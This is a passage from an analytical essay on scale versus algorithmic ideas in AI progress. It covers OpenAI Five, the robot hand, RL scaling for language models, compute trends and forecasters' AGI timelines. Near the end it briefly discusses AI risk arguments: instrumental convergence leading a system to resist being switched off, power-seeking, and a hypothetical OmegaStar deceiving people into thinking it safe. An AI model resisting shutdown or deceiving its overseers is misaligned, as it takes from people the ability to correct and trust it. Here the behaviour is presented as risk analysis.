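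Dismissing a method because its parts were old would also be inconsistent. In 2017 Irpan praised AlphaGo for combining learning from human games, RL and tree search, all of which already existed, in a way nobody had tried before. If that combination counts as a new idea, then randomization that gets harder as a policy with memory improves should count too.

Some of the dispute is only about words. Hernandez and Brown treat how many GPUs one project can use productively as a scientific question, which the work on batch sizes was meant to answer. That work could count as "scale", because it lets people use more compute, or as "ideas", because researchers had to discover the results.

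If the engineering is routine, money is enough, and any lab with a large budget should be able to get similar results on a new task soon after it decides to try, but if it takes insight, a lab can spend the same amount and get nothing. The studies of PPO suggest the answer is in between. Most of the additions to the algorithm are simple enough for a competent team to copy in an afternoon, but somebody has to find out which ones a new task needs.

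### The projects nobody hears about

OpenAI's results came to wide attention because they worked, and laboratories rarely announce expensive training runs that fail. If ten teams each scaled up a known method on a hard task and only the two that succeeded published, readers would see a perfect record. There is no list of failed runs, so nobody outside the labs can calculate a success rate.

OpenAI's papers do mention some attempts that didn't work. The Dota team dropped its other algorithms and ran out of time while working with 25 heroes. The robotics team tried to give its vision network a memory so that it could follow a Rubik's Cube with unaltered stickers, but gave up because the network was too hard to train in the time available. None of these attempts shows that scaling would have failed in the end. However, they were side efforts within successful projects, and a project that failed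 altogether would have left even less of a published record.

In February 2018, Irpan said that when people asked him whether RL could solve their problem, he told them it couldn't, and by his rough estimate he was right at least 70% of the time. Few of those people can have had OpenAI's budget, but most problems people bring to RL also lack a fast simulator and a clear score.

The two projects are also weaker evidence than two independent successes would be. They shared a laboratory, an algorithm and a training system, and four people co-wrote both the Dota 2 and Dactyl papers. DeepMind's AlphaStar is a more independent case. Its team worked at the same time as OpenAI's and on a similar scale, and reached professional level at StarCraft II, a game in which the agents of 2017 had not won a single match. But Berner and colleagues point out that AlphaStar used information from human games and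 trained in a league, where some agents were trained to beat particular others. AlphaStar is a second example of large-scale RL succeeding at a long strategy game, but it doesn't isolate the effect of compute any better than the Dota 2 project does.

### What follows for the three claims

Selective reporting does little to weaken claim (a). One real success can show that a known algorithm goes further than people expected, even if many failures went unreported, and people had recorded their doubts beforehand. OpenAI Five establishes the claim for long team games with a simulator. Dactyl extends it to one kind of robot task, where compute helped only when combined with suitable randomization. In both cases the wording should be "with more compute, good engineering and a workable way of exploring". Step 5 is too strong because it leaves out the last two conditions.

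Claim (b), that scale has driven AI progress more than ideas have, needs evidence from the whole field. Hernandez and Brown made one of the first attempts to supply it, at OpenAI, in 2020. They combined the 300,000-fold growth in compute between 2012 and 2018 with a 25-fold gain in the efficiency of image classifiers over the same period:

300,000 × 25 = 7,500,000

By this estimate, the largest projects of 2018 had 7.5 million times the effective compute of those in 2012. Because the two factors multiply, their shares have to be compared on a logarithmic scale:

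log(300,000) / log(7,500,000) ≈ 0.80

Compute would then account for about 80% of the growth. But image classification may not be typical. In machine translation, a new network design, the transformer, cut the compute needed to match a 2014 system by a factor of 61 in three years. Hernandez and Brown also think their method understates algorithmic progress, because it measures gains only after a system has first reached the level in question. Earlier gains go unmeasured because researchers don't train the less efficient systems to that level. For example, they guess that reaching AlphaGo's level by simply enlarging DQN, DeepMind's Atari-playing network of 2013, could easily have taken 1,000 times more compute.

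They suggest that such unobserved gains might be worth another factor of 100 or more. Including a factor of 100 lowers compute's share to about 62%, close to Irpan's 60–40. Both figures are guesses and their agreement is a coincidence, but the calculation shows how much the answer depends on a quantity that nobody has measured. Hernandez and Brown were unsure whether hardware or algorithms had contributed more. The Dota 2 and robot-hand projects can't resolve that question, and the robot hand suggests that the two contributions may not be separable at all.

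These projects provide almost no support for claim (c), that scaling known methods is enough for general AI, and *The Bitter Lesson* doesn't support it either. Sutton wanted researchers to stop building their own discoveries into AI systems and look for general methods that can make discoveries, but he did not say that researchers had already found all the methods they would need.

The Dota team's own published claim was much narrower. Berner and colleagues hypothesized that their methods could solve any continuous, zero-sum contest between two teams, provided that hundreds of thousands of copies can run in parallel. That would include many video games but not tying a shoelace, running a company or doing research, which have neither an opponent to practise against nor a simulator good enough to learn in.

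## Whether the lesson carried over to language models

Berner and colleagues limited their prediction to two-team contests that a computer can simulate many times. Since then, the largest RL projects have trained language models to answer questions and write programs, tasks that usually involve no opponent.

### Where self-play works

In 2024, Irpan recalled that Sutskever had valued self-play as a way to turn compute into data. Irpan agreed that this worked, but only in a narrow range of cases. The world had to be game-like, contain at most a few hundred different things, reset easily, and run faster than real time. It also needed a true score that was neither too easy nor too hard to earn.

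Dota 2 meets these conditions, but negotiating a contract does not, because it takes weeks, the other side won't start again after a bad offer, and people can disagree about who did well.

Difficulty matters because an agent that always wins or always loses can soon predict the result, so it learns almost nothing from another game. Self-play keeps the games even, but a collection of math problems doesn't adjust to the model's ability, so somebody has to choose problems of the right difficulty.

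### Why RL now starts from a pretrained model

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and typically chooses each one from a list of about 100,000. If an untrained model picks tokens at random, its chance of writing a particular ten-token answer is 1 in (10^5)^10, or 1 in 10^50, which is too small for any feasible amount of compute to overcome.

Pretraining changes the odds. The model first learns to predict the next token in an enormous amount of existing text, and afterwards it solves some problems some of the time. If it solves a given problem once in 20 attempts, then 16 attempts include at least one success with probability

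1 − 0.95^16 ≈ 56%

and RL can make whatever worked more likely.

Prediction also gives the model much more feedback than RL does. The model learns something from every token it predicts, whereas in RL on a math problem it may write thousands of tokens and then receive a single score. Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford who studies AI scaling, estimates that RL gets less than a ten-thousandth as much information from each unit of compute as prediction does.

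Irpan had long defended deep RL from scratch as a useful way to compare methods, but he expected people to eventually apply RL to models trained in some other way, which they did. By 2024 he attributed 80% of AI progress to compute, up from 65% in 2020, and he credited much of the change to what next-token prediction had achieved.

The Dota recipe lacked broad knowledge of the world, which language models get from text that people wrote. OpenAI Five could do without it because Dota 2 is a small world that an agent can explore without prior knowledge. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, describes the methods of modern AI as mostly "harnessing" the intelligence that comes from training a predictor on a very large body of data. This supports the scaling view in general, because pretraining also improves with compute. It gives less support to the plan that Brockman sent Musk in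 January 2018, in which self-play among competing agents was the credible path.

### The first reasoning models

OpenAI returned to large-scale RL with what it calls reasoning models. These write out a long chain of thought before they answer, and RL rewards them when the answer is right. According to Pachocki, the first results that made OpenAI confident it could scale this training came in mid-2023, in a project called RLSlow. He spent the night of those results at the office with "Szymon", presumably Szymon Sidor from the Dota team.

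The project led to o1 in 2024 and then o3. When OpenAI announced o1, it published a chart of the model's score on a high-school mathematics contest, the AIME. The score rose steadily each time OpenAI multiplied either the compute used for RL or the compute the model used to answer.

Better evidence appeared in December 2026, when Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, compared pretraining loss with overall capability. Jared Kaplan is a co-founder of Anthropic, OpenAI's main rival. Pretraining loss measures how poorly a model predicts text before RL begins, so lower is better. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese summary, gives these figures for OpenAI's models:

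| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | About 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | About 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | About 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4o and o3 predicted text almost equally well, but o3 scored 22 points higher on the index. GPT-4.5 predicted text much better than either but scored only 10 points higher than GPT-4o. Three versions of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet also predicted text almost equally well, but scored 130, 133 and 140.

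Only part of the gain over GPT-4o comes from RL making the model better at reasoning, because o1 and o3 also reason for much longer before answering. Ord estimated that this longer reasoning accounted for most of the improvement in the first reasoning models. But RL trained the models to use the extra time productively.

### A curve for RL on language models

How much does more RL help? Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, spent more than 400,000 GPU-hours on this question. They mostly trained a model with 8 billion parameters on about 52,000 math problems whose answers a program could check. The model made 16 attempts at each problem in a batch, and every 100 updates they tested it on 1,000 problems they had held back. The share of attempts it got right followed an S-shaped curve:

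R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

R(C) is the pass rate after using compute C, and R₀ is the starting pass rate. A is the ceiling the pass rate approaches, C_mid is the compute that yields half of the possible gain, and B sets how steep the curve is. In one of the fits, B was about 2. The model then gets 50% of the possible gain at C_mid, 80% at twice that compute, 94% at four times and 99% at ten times.

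Khatri and colleagues fitted the curve to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of their longest run and correctly predicted the next 50,000. This is a much longer and cleaner test than anyone made with Dota 2, where the game and the agent kept changing. However, the curve eventually levels off. A model can run out of things to learn from a fixed set of problems, whereas OpenAI Five always had more to learn because its opponent improved whenever it did. Khatri and colleagues dropped any problem that the model already solved 90% of the time, because further practice on it taught the model very little.

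The ceiling also depended on the method. The team compared its own recipe, ScaleRL, with several that AI companies had published, and ScaleRL had the highest ceiling, at 0.61. Calculating the network's last layer with more decimal places raised the ceiling of an earlier version from 0.52 to 0.61, a larger difference than the roughly 0.02 between three repeats of the same training. Some methods that looked better in short runs did worse in long ones, so a lab that tests ideas only at small scale can easily choose the wrong one.

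Khatri and colleagues assembled ScaleRL from existing methods, and their starting point still used a version of PPO's clipping. The training system also resembles Rapid, which OpenAI used for Dota 2. One group of GPUs generates answers, switching to new parameters partway through, while another group updates the network. Removing single components from the finished recipe hardly changed the performance ceiling, though it usually made training less efficient. The earlier studies of PPO had also found that the details of a known algorithm mattered.

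Allowing longer outputs and starting from a larger model were better ways to raise the limit on performance than adding RL compute. Letting the model write up to 32,000 tokens instead of 14,000 slowed its early progress but eventually led to better performance. A larger pretrained model outperformed the 8-billion-parameter one while using a sixth of the RL compute. The gains from RL therefore depend heavily on the model it starts from.

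### Ord's case that the returns are poor

In October 2025, Ord argued that RL on language models scales badly and had looked good mainly because companies started from so little. His argument goes like this:

1. In OpenAI's o1 chart, 100 times more thinking raised the AIME score from about 20% to 80%, while 100 times more RL raised it only from about 33% to 66%.
2. At that rate, going from 20% to 80% through RL alone takes 10,000 times more compute. A later chart for o3 agrees, with a rise from 26% to 88% over a 10,000-fold increase.
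3. Earlier estimates suggest that 1,000 times more thinking is worth about as much as 100 times more pretraining, which is roughly the step from one GPT generation to the next.
4. RL needs twice as many factors of ten as thinking does, so a step of that size would take a million times more RL.

The low starting point made this affordable. If RL adds 1% to the cost of pretraining, ten times more RL raises the total cost from 1.01 to 1.1 times the cost of pretraining. Once a company spends as much on RL as on pretraining, ten times more RL raises the total from 2 to 11 times the cost of pretraining, a factor of 5.5. Ord thought xAI had reached that point with Grok 4 in July 2025 and that other companies were not far behind. Khatri and colleagues' figures fit his account of RL growing quickly from a small share of compute. DeepSeek's R1-Zero used only 3.75% as much compute for RL as for pretraining,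 and OpenAI increased its RL compute more than tenfold between o1 and o3.

Ord's point about cost is hard to dispute, but the factor of a million is much less certain. It is the product of several rough estimates, and the first comes from a chart on which OpenAI had removed the numbers from the compute axis. On Khatri and colleagues' curve with B = 2, going from 20% to 80% of the possible gain takes four times the compute, whereas Ord estimates that going from 20% to 80% on the AIME takes 10,000 times. The two are not strictly comparable, because one describes progress towards a ceiling on similar problems and the other a score on a public contest. But the difference suggests that the amount of RL compute needed for a given gain in ability is not fixed. A better training recipe or a better pretrained model changes it.

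### What happened in 2026

Ord concluded that people should lower their expectations of progress from scaling, but so far progress has sped up. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that the best score on its capability index grew almost twice as fast after April 2024, roughly when reasoning models appeared, as it had before. This is compatible with Ord's view, because he accepted that the early gains were large and took little compute. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) is slightly harder to reconcile with his view. It tested four measures of capability in April 2026 and found strong evidence of acceleration in three, which it attributed to reasoning models.

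Part of the explanation may be that pretraining recovered. Ord thought it had stalled, and OpenAI's own figures support this for the period he was writing about. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that OpenAI's pretraining hardly improved between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later, apart from the larger GPT-4.5. Nearly all of the company's progress in those years came from work after pretraining. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, find that since February 2026 pretraining loss has fallen about seven times faster than before, by 0.156 a year instead of 0.022.

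Ord suspects that this bend is an artifact of how OpenAI measured the loss. Mowshowitz doubts it, but acknowledges that OpenAI used only a small amount of text for the test. If the bend is real, Ord loses one of his premises, but he could still be right about RL. The continued progress could even have come from companies moving money back to pretraining once RL became expensive.

The narrow range that Irpan described has also widened somewhat. Math and programming were natural starting points because a program can check the answer, and Pachocki says in an interview that OpenAI chose math as its guide for this reason. According to The Transcript Desk's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist on Continual Learning Hype, RL Beyond Code*, he also sees "very encouraging signs" for RL on tasks that are harder to check. He thinks such tasks have much in common with very long ones. Even if a year-long math project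 has a clear goal, it is hard to score the first day's work. This is the same credit assignment problem that people eased in Dota 2 by writing rewards for towers and gold. Pachocki hopes that models will learn to judge partial progress themselves. He gave no measurements, and in his September essay he conceded that current algorithms generally improve easily measured abilities faster than other abilities.

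### Scale or ideas?

By late 2026, some of the people who had done most to establish the scaling view were giving algorithms much of the credit for recent progress. Kaplan, who helped write both the batch-size theory that drew on Dota 2 and the scaling laws for language models, wrote in December that algorithmic progress had dominated the recent growth in capabilities. The same day, Sam McCandlish, his co-author on both and another co-founder of Anthropic, said that most of the Claude models the company released in 2026 took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, including some that advanced the state of the art (凤凰网, *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs*, 2026).

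backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, adds that the figure includes RL, though a reply there points out that "most" leaves room for the largest models to have used more. And 10^26 operations is still about 1,500 times the published total for OpenAI Five. Kaplan and McCandlish are saying that compute explains less of the recent improvement than outsiders assumed, which is different from saying that small computers would do.

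Estimates of the rate of algorithmic progress vary widely. Ho and colleagues, in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), put many tests on one scale and estimated that the compute needed for a given capability falls about sixfold a year, compared with threefold in an earlier estimate for pretraining. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) estimated 16- to 60-fold a year for models catching up with an earlier leader. A reader on LessWrong objected that this result depends on a few models, such as Llama 3.1 405B and Grok 3, whose makers had used a lot of compute to make up for inefficient methods. Leaving those out would probably bring the estimate close to the older ones.

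"Algorithmic" is also a misleading word for what these studies measure. As Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* explains, they count any reduction in training compute, including reductions from better data. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, tried to separate the effects of data and methods by training small models with every combination of the public methods and datasets of 2019 to 2025. Better data reduced the compute needed by a factor of 12.0, and better methods by a factor of 3.7. Together that is a 44-fold reduction over six years, or about 1.9-fold a year, well below the other estimates.

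The size of their runs may explain part of the gap. None used more than 10^19 operations, and some improvements help only in much larger runs. Davidson (2026) illustrates this in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* with invented numbers, where one network design reduces the compute needed by 10% at 10^20 operations and by a factor of four at 10^25. The transformer, which replaced LSTMs in language models, is a real example. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* reports that its advantage over LSTMs grows with scale, and OpenAI Five's network was mostly an LSTM. Patel and Han likewise think that model research contributed mainly by making it possible to use larger amounts of compute at all.

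This removes much of the apparent conflict between Kaplan and Pachocki, who thinks people discover new algorithms as they scale up. Suppose a new design gives no benefit in a small run but cuts the compute needed by a factor of four in a large one. In a study of efficiency, that saving counts as algorithmic, but nobody would have noticed it without the larger computer. Kaplan and McCandlish's figure is also for training individual models, while Pachocki is talking about all the compute a laboratory has access to, including what it uses for thousands of experiments. A company can use a lot of compute to learn how to train a final model that needs only a modest amount, much as Rerun beat OpenAI Five with a fifth of the compute. Kaplan himself calls compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research.

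Pachocki and Kaplan do disagree about pretraining loss. Pachocki wants companies to use it, along with other measurements, to set shared limits on how fast they advance. Kaplan answers that it doesn't measure what RL adds, and the figures for o3 and GPT-4.5 support him.

A bigger disagreement concerns what would happen if compute stopped growing. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, assume that investment in compute also produces algorithmic progress, so slower growth in compute would slow algorithmic progress too. McCandlish expects that progress could accelerate even without much larger training runs, because AI systems are taking over more of the research on algorithms. This is hard to settle from the past record, since compute and algorithms have improved together throughout. Pachocki's position is somewhere between the two. He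 also expects AI to do more and more of the research, but calls that "a more dramatic form of scaling intelligence with compute".

In 2017 Sutskever attributed 95% of progress to running big experiments quickly, but in late 2025 he said that the field was returning to research after a period of scaling. This is only a partial reversal, because in 2017 he already thought that AI lacked important ideas and wanted large computers to find them. His 2025 statement conflicts with claim (c), that scaling known methods is enough for general AI. Pachocki comes closer to accepting that claim. When he was asked in his interview whether continued scaling of pretraining and RL was the best path to systems that keep learning, he said that it had brought the most progress so far and that many improvements "will simply come from scale", though he too expected to need more ideas.

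## How the scaling reading shaped expectations of AI risk

If most improvements come from scale, as Pachocki expects, the arrival of very capable AI depends largely on how much companies spend on computers. People who worry about AI risk have taken this reasoning further, roughly as follows:

1. Known methods keep improving with more compute, and no missing idea stands between them and general AI.
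2. Progress therefore depends mostly on money and chips, which companies can plan for, and less on breakthroughs, which they can't.
3. General AI may therefore come sooner than it would if researchers still had several big ideas to find.
4. Nobody yet knows how to make such a system reliably safe, and buying more chips doesn't by itself produce that knowledge.
5. So companies may build general AI before anyone can make it safe.

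The Dota 2 results bear mainly on the first half of step 1. They are less relevant to the second half, claim (c), because an agent can play a 45-minute game well without having everything that general AI needs.

In *My AI Timelines Have Sped Up*, Irpan (2020) made the economic argument that the supply of ideas depends on how many people work on machine learning, while consumer demand worldwide pays for faster hardware. He thought consumer demand was the much stronger force. The robot hand is a partial counterexample, because OpenAI closed its robotics team for lack of data, which more computers alone would not have supplied.

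The projects provide very little evidence on step 4. Training did produce behavior that nobody wanted, such as five heroes crowding into one lane, but the team could see it in the games and change the training. The winner of a Dota 2 game is also obvious. The harder cases for safety are tasks where people can't tell a good result from a bad one, and systems that behave well in training but differently elsewhere.

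Dario Amodei, who worked at OpenAI during the Dota project and now runs Anthropic, has given a reason to think that scale alone won't solve the safety problem. A language model learns facts about the world by learning to predict what comes next, but he pointed out that prediction leaves open what the model should value. Pachocki partly disagrees that safety research is a separate effort that falls behind. He says that progress on safety has usually been intertwined with general AI progress, and that researchers could only start monitoring a model's written reasoning once reasoning models existed. If he is right, better models help safety researchers, but some safety work can't begin until dangerous systems are close.

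### The trend in "AI and compute"

In May 2018, about six weeks before it announced OpenAI Five, OpenAI linked growing compute to the need to prepare. Its *AI and compute* (2018) estimated how much compute went into well-known AI systems and found that the amount used in the largest training runs had doubled every 3.4 months since 2012. (The first version gave 3.5 months, according to AI Impacts' *Trend in compute used in training for headline AI results*.) Its chart included the one-on-one Dota 2 bot.

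Where a paper did not give enough detail to count operations directly, OpenAI worked from the hardware. AlexNet trained on two graphics cards for about five and a half days, and OpenAI assumed that the cards ran at a third of their top speed:

2 × 0.00158 petaflop/s × 5.5 days × 0.33 ≈ 0.006 petaflop/s-days

AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's Go program of October 2017, used about 1,860 petaflop/s-days, more than 300,000 times as much, or about 18 doublings. OpenAI aimed for estimates accurate to within a factor of two or three. If the estimates at both ends were off by a factor of three in opposite directions, the number of doublings would be 15 or 21, so the growth was certainly fast.

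OpenAI attributed most of the growth in training compute to the use of more chips in parallel. It estimated that the hardware for the largest runs cost less than $10 million to buy, while the world spent $1 trillion a year on hardware, so it saw plenty of room for growth. It concluded that "even the reasonable potential for rapid increases in capabilities" made it critical to start addressing safety and malicious use immediately.

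This is a careful argument for preparing for something that might happen, as people would for a flood. It contains no prediction of general AI by any date, and it includes the caveat that massive compute sometimes only exposes the weaknesses of current algorithms. Brockman was less careful. He used the trend to argue that "near-term AGI" was plausible, and told a committee of the US House of Representatives that he expected the trend to continue for five years with proven hardware.

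### Could the trend last, and what did it imply?

Carey (2018), in *Interpreting AI compute trends*, worked out when the money would run out. Compute in the largest experiments was growing tenfold every 0.97 years. The price of computing was falling tenfold every 4 to 12 years, so the cost of the largest experiments was growing by

1/0.97 − 1/12 ≈ 0.95 or 1/0.97 − 1/4 ≈ 0.78

powers of ten a year. Carey put the cost of AlphaGo Zero at about $10 million. The most he could imagine the US government spending on one experiment was $200 billion, or 1% of GDP, about what it spent on the Manhattan Project at its peak. That is 4.3 powers of ten more, which the trend would cover in 4.5 to 5.5 years. (Carey's own answer is 5 to 6 years, because of a small slip in combining the two rates.) A technology company with $20 billion to spend would drop out about a year earlier. Much cheaper specialized chips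 might extend the trend to ten years.

But even a few more years of such growth would have provided enough compute to simulate a human brain through childhood. By a middling estimate, simulating a brain takes 10^18 operations a second, which comes to about 6.6 million petaflop/s-days over eighteen years. The trend would have reached that total in three and a half years. A system with that much compute, and with a learning algorithm and data as good as a person's, might learn to do what an eighteen-year-old can.

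Estimates of how much computing a brain does during childhood range from 200 petaflop/s-days to about 7 × 10^13, which is wide enough to support almost any forecast. OpenAI Five later used 770, well above the lowest estimate, and learned only to play Dota 2 with 17 heroes. Either the brain does more computing than the lowest estimate assumes, or OpenAI's learning algorithm was far less efficient than a child's. Carey was unsure which milestone mattered and suggested the simpler test of whether general AI is as close to AlphaGo Zero as AlphaGo Zero is to AlexNet. Anyone who thinks it is further away would expect it to take more than six years.

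In *Reinterpreting “AI and Compute”*, Garfinkel accepted OpenAI's figures but argued that they could just as easily imply longer timelines. People already knew how much AI had improved since 2012. If that improvement took far more compute than they had realized, compute must bring less improvement than they had thought. For example, someone who assumed that compute doubled every two years would have credited the progress since 2012 to about a sevenfold increase, or 2.8 doublings. If it actually took 18 doublings, each one achieved only about a sixth as much. Garfinkel also argued that the growth in compute was less sustainable than people had assumed, so progress should slow soon.

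Garfinkel thought this was the normal way to read such data. When drug companies spend more and more on research without discovering new drugs any faster, people see it as a bad sign for future drug discovery. He wanted to know why AI should be different.

*On AI and Compute*, a March 2019 post on a forum for effective altruists, is a reply to Garfinkel. It treats a system's capability as the product of its compute and the quality of its algorithms. If systems use more compute than expected, either their algorithms are worse than people thought or the systems are more capable. Garfinkel's conclusion that the algorithms are worse holds only if people can already judge capability fairly precisely. The post concedes that he was probably right about the algorithms, but still predicts more impressive advances as compute approaches the brain's.

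A commenter there drew what seems the most useful distinction. Researchers who forecast by watching progress, without knowing how much compute it took, should lengthen their timelines when they learn the true figure, while those who forecast by comparing computers with brains should shorten theirs, since the necessary compute will arrive sooner. Garfinkel had acknowledged the second case in a footnote, but he doubted anyone could show that having the necessary compute would be almost enough on its own.

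The post also described a danger that could arise even if known methods aren't enough for general AI. The necessary compute might become available while an idea is still missing. Because hardware keeps getting cheaper, more and more companies and governments could then use the idea as soon as somebody found it. Software breakthroughs are harder to monitor and foresee than new data centers, so general AI might come later than the scaling view suggests but with less warning.

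### What the trend did next

The trend stopped around the time OpenAI published it. According to *“AI and Compute” trend isn’t predictive of what is happening*, compute in the largest training runs less than doubled between 2018 and 2021, whereas the trend implied about ten doublings. Growth ended well before it reached the limits Carey had presented as upper bounds.

Training AlphaGo Zero took about 1.6 × 10^23 operations. If compute had kept doubling every 3.4 months, the largest training runs would have reached 10^26 operations by the middle of 2020. Instead, they grew by less than one doubling and remained hundreds of times smaller than that. Growth continued afterwards, but more slowly than OpenAI's trend. Whitfill and colleagues treat compute as having grown at a constant rate from 2019 to 2025 and doubt that this rate will last until 2030. 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with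 AGI timelines in 2026?* lists Epoch AI's finding that the world's total AI computing capacity was doubling every seven months, but that capacity serves users and experiments as well as the largest training runs.

Garfinkel was therefore right to doubt that the growth would last. He was less accurate in expecting progress to slow down with it. OpenAI's large language model GPT-3 appeared in 2020, during the lull, and by most measures AI has improved faster since 2024 than before. But he assumed that compute was one of the main drivers of progress. If compute growth slowed and AI kept improving, better algorithms and data must have made up much of the difference. This makes it harder to explain nearly all progress by scale. It also weakens step 2, because governments can't be sure of slowing AI down by limiting chips alone.

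### Irpan's forecasts

Several times over nine years, Alex Irpan wrote down how much of AI progress he attributed to compute, so readers can see what changed his mind. He defined AGI as a system that matches or exceeds people at 95% or more of economically valuable work.

| Date of the estimate | Compute's share of progress | 10% chance of AGI by | 50% chance by | 90% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
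| 2015 | 50% | 2045 | 2050 | 2070 |
| June 2018 | 60% | – | – | – |
| August 2020 | 65% | 2035 | 2045 | 2070 |
| January 2024 | 80% | 2028 | 2045 | 2070 |

Only the second row reflects a direct reaction to OpenAI Five, which surprised Irpan because plain PPO could handle such long games. The Dota result therefore accounts for at most 10 of the 30 percentage points.

In his 2020 post, Irpan gave several reasons for his earlier dates, listing compute last. He had often been surprised in the previous five years, mostly by how well things worked, so he spread his forecast over a longer period. He thought he had underestimated how much software and other research tools would improve. He had also expected the need to label ever larger datasets by hand to hold the field back, but learning from unlabeled data had improved, and GPT-3 had learned from unlabeled text. He had changed his forecast before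 people began experimenting with GPT-3, but GPT-3 prompted him to write the post.

One robotics researcher had a low opinion of the Rubik's Cube hand. He thought the paper read like an account of a year spent finding out which features of the simulator to randomize, with no lesson that would carry over to other robots. He found language models more impressive as evidence for the scaling view than the research in his own field.

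By 2024, Irpan remembered the evidence for scaling as most of the reason for his 2020 change, which is a simpler explanation than the one he gave at the time. The only date he moved in his new forecast was the one for a 10% chance of AGI, which he put seven years earlier, at 2028. He gave AGI a 25% chance by 2035 and kept the 50% date at 2045. He explained that if scaling keeps working, AGI probably won't take long, and if it stops, AGI will take a while. Someone can therefore become much more convinced of the scaling view without changing their 50% date, because the main effect is on the chance that AGI comes very soon.

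### Irpan's move to safety research

Later in 2024, Irpan left robotics for the AI safety team at Google DeepMind. He said he wanted a change after eight years on the robotics team. He also liked reinforcement learning, but robotics had turned to imitating human demonstrations, and he expected useful agents to appear in software sooner than in robots. Finally, he thought the risks of AI were real.

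Irpan's case for the last point doesn't mention Dota 2. He argued that people often train a system on a goal that differs slightly from the one they have in mind, and that systems often fail in situations nobody tested. People now catch these problems by watching closely, but Irpan doubted that this would work for systems that are better than people at a task or produce millions of results a second. He also accepted a theory called instrumental convergence, which holds that a capable system may come to protect itself even if nobody trained it to, since it can't achieve most goals once it is switched off.

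He considered scale when judging how soon this could matter. He thought the chance of current methods reaching superhuman AI was low but "higher than I'm comfortable with". He also repeated an argument by the writer Holden Karnofsky that AI could transform the world before it reaches AGI. A company with enough hardware to train a model can also run a huge number of copies of it, which might outdo people through their numbers alone. On this argument, more compute adds to the danger even if the models stop getting smarter.

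Irpan put the chance that AI "will wreck everything" at around 2%. He got there by asking a series of questions: how likely is transformative AI by a certain date, how likely is it to pursue goals, how likely is it to seek power if it does, and how likely is it to succeed? With invented numbers, such a calculation might look like this:

50% × 40% × 50% × 20% = 2%

The scaling view mostly affects the first number. If scaling made transformative AI certain to arrive by that date, the result in this example would double to 4%. The other three numbers concern what such a system would want and what it could do, and the Dota 2 and robot-hand results provide little evidence about either. Irpan thinks a 2% risk of this kind is worth working on.

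The 2018 results therefore had a small influence on his change of career. They moved him some way towards the scaling view, which made advanced AI seem nearer, and this was one of several reasons he changed careers.

### Amodei's "Big Blob of Compute"

Amodei came to the scaling view earlier and held it more strongly. While at OpenAI he wrote a document called "The Big Blob of Compute Hypothesis", and he described it in February 2026 to the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (Patel, *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*). Its main point was that clever new techniques don't matter very much. He remembered listing seven things that do:

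- the amount of compute
- the amount of data
- the quality of the data, which should cover a broad range
- the length of training
- a training goal that keeps working at any scale, such as predicting text or earning a reward
- two points about keeping the numbers inside the network stable

By this list, OpenAI Five had nearly everything except broad data. It had a great deal of compute, ten months of training, a clear reward and as many practice games as it could use, but it practised only Dota 2. The robot hand also lacked broad data, since it practised with one object at a time. Amodei thinks breadth made language models general. In his account, GPT-1 learned mostly from fiction and did poorly on other kinds of text, and GPT-2 began to generalize after OpenAI trained it on a wide selection of web pages.

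Dota's contribution to the document is hard to judge because Amodei's dates conflict. He told Patel that he had held the hypothesis since 2017, but also that GPT-1, which OpenAI released in June 2018, had just come out when he wrote the document. If he wrote it in 2017, he could have drawn only on the one-on-one bot, but by June 2018 he would have known that OpenAI Five was beating amateur teams. He mentioned Dota, AlphaGo and robotics as part of the background, and said that the document was not about language models in particular.

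Amodei gave a fuller history in an earlier interview, from 2023 (Patel, *Dario Amodei (Anthropic CEO) — The hidden pattern behind every AI breakthrough*). In his first AI job, at Baidu, he was asked to build the best speech recognition system he could. He tried more layers, longer training and more data, and the results improved in a regular way. Then he met Sutskever, who told him that "the models, they just want to learn", and he began to suspect the pattern was general. Between 2014 and 2017 he saw it again in other areas, including Dota and robotics. Many people considered robotics a counterexample, but Amodei thought the pattern held for the data available in robotics and there just wasn't enough of it. He said GPT-1 was what really convinced him, because people could adapt it to many different tasks with a little extra training.

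Dota was one of several results that confirmed the scaling view for Dario Amodei. It came after speech recognition and before language, which settled the question for him. He recalled giving the scaling view about a 50% chance in 2019, which he thought was much higher than most people gave it. By 2026 he was 90% confident that within ten years AI would amount to what he calls a "country of geniuses in a data center".

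Amodei's interest in the dangers of AI may not have come from scaling. By 2005 he had read Ray Kurzweil, who predicted machines smarter than people, and some early writing by Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the best-known writers on the risk that advanced AI will destroy humanity. At the time, Amodei thought the AI he saw was nowhere near what they described. Scaling seems to have made their ideas more urgent to him.

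### Kokotajlo's OmegaStar

Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster now at the AI Futures Project, used game-playing agents more directly. In 2021 he asked what people could build with the ideas of 2020 and a trillion times as much compute. One of his answers was OmegaStar, a vastly larger descendant of DeepMind's AlphaStar that would learn many games instead of one. He expected such a system to plan, understand its own strategic situation and be able to deceive people into thinking it was safe.

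A critic granted that a trillion times more compute is a lot, but objected that the scenario doesn't describe what the resulting system could do. Kokotajlo replied that people can extend the existing trends and see that the results already look impressive and frightening.

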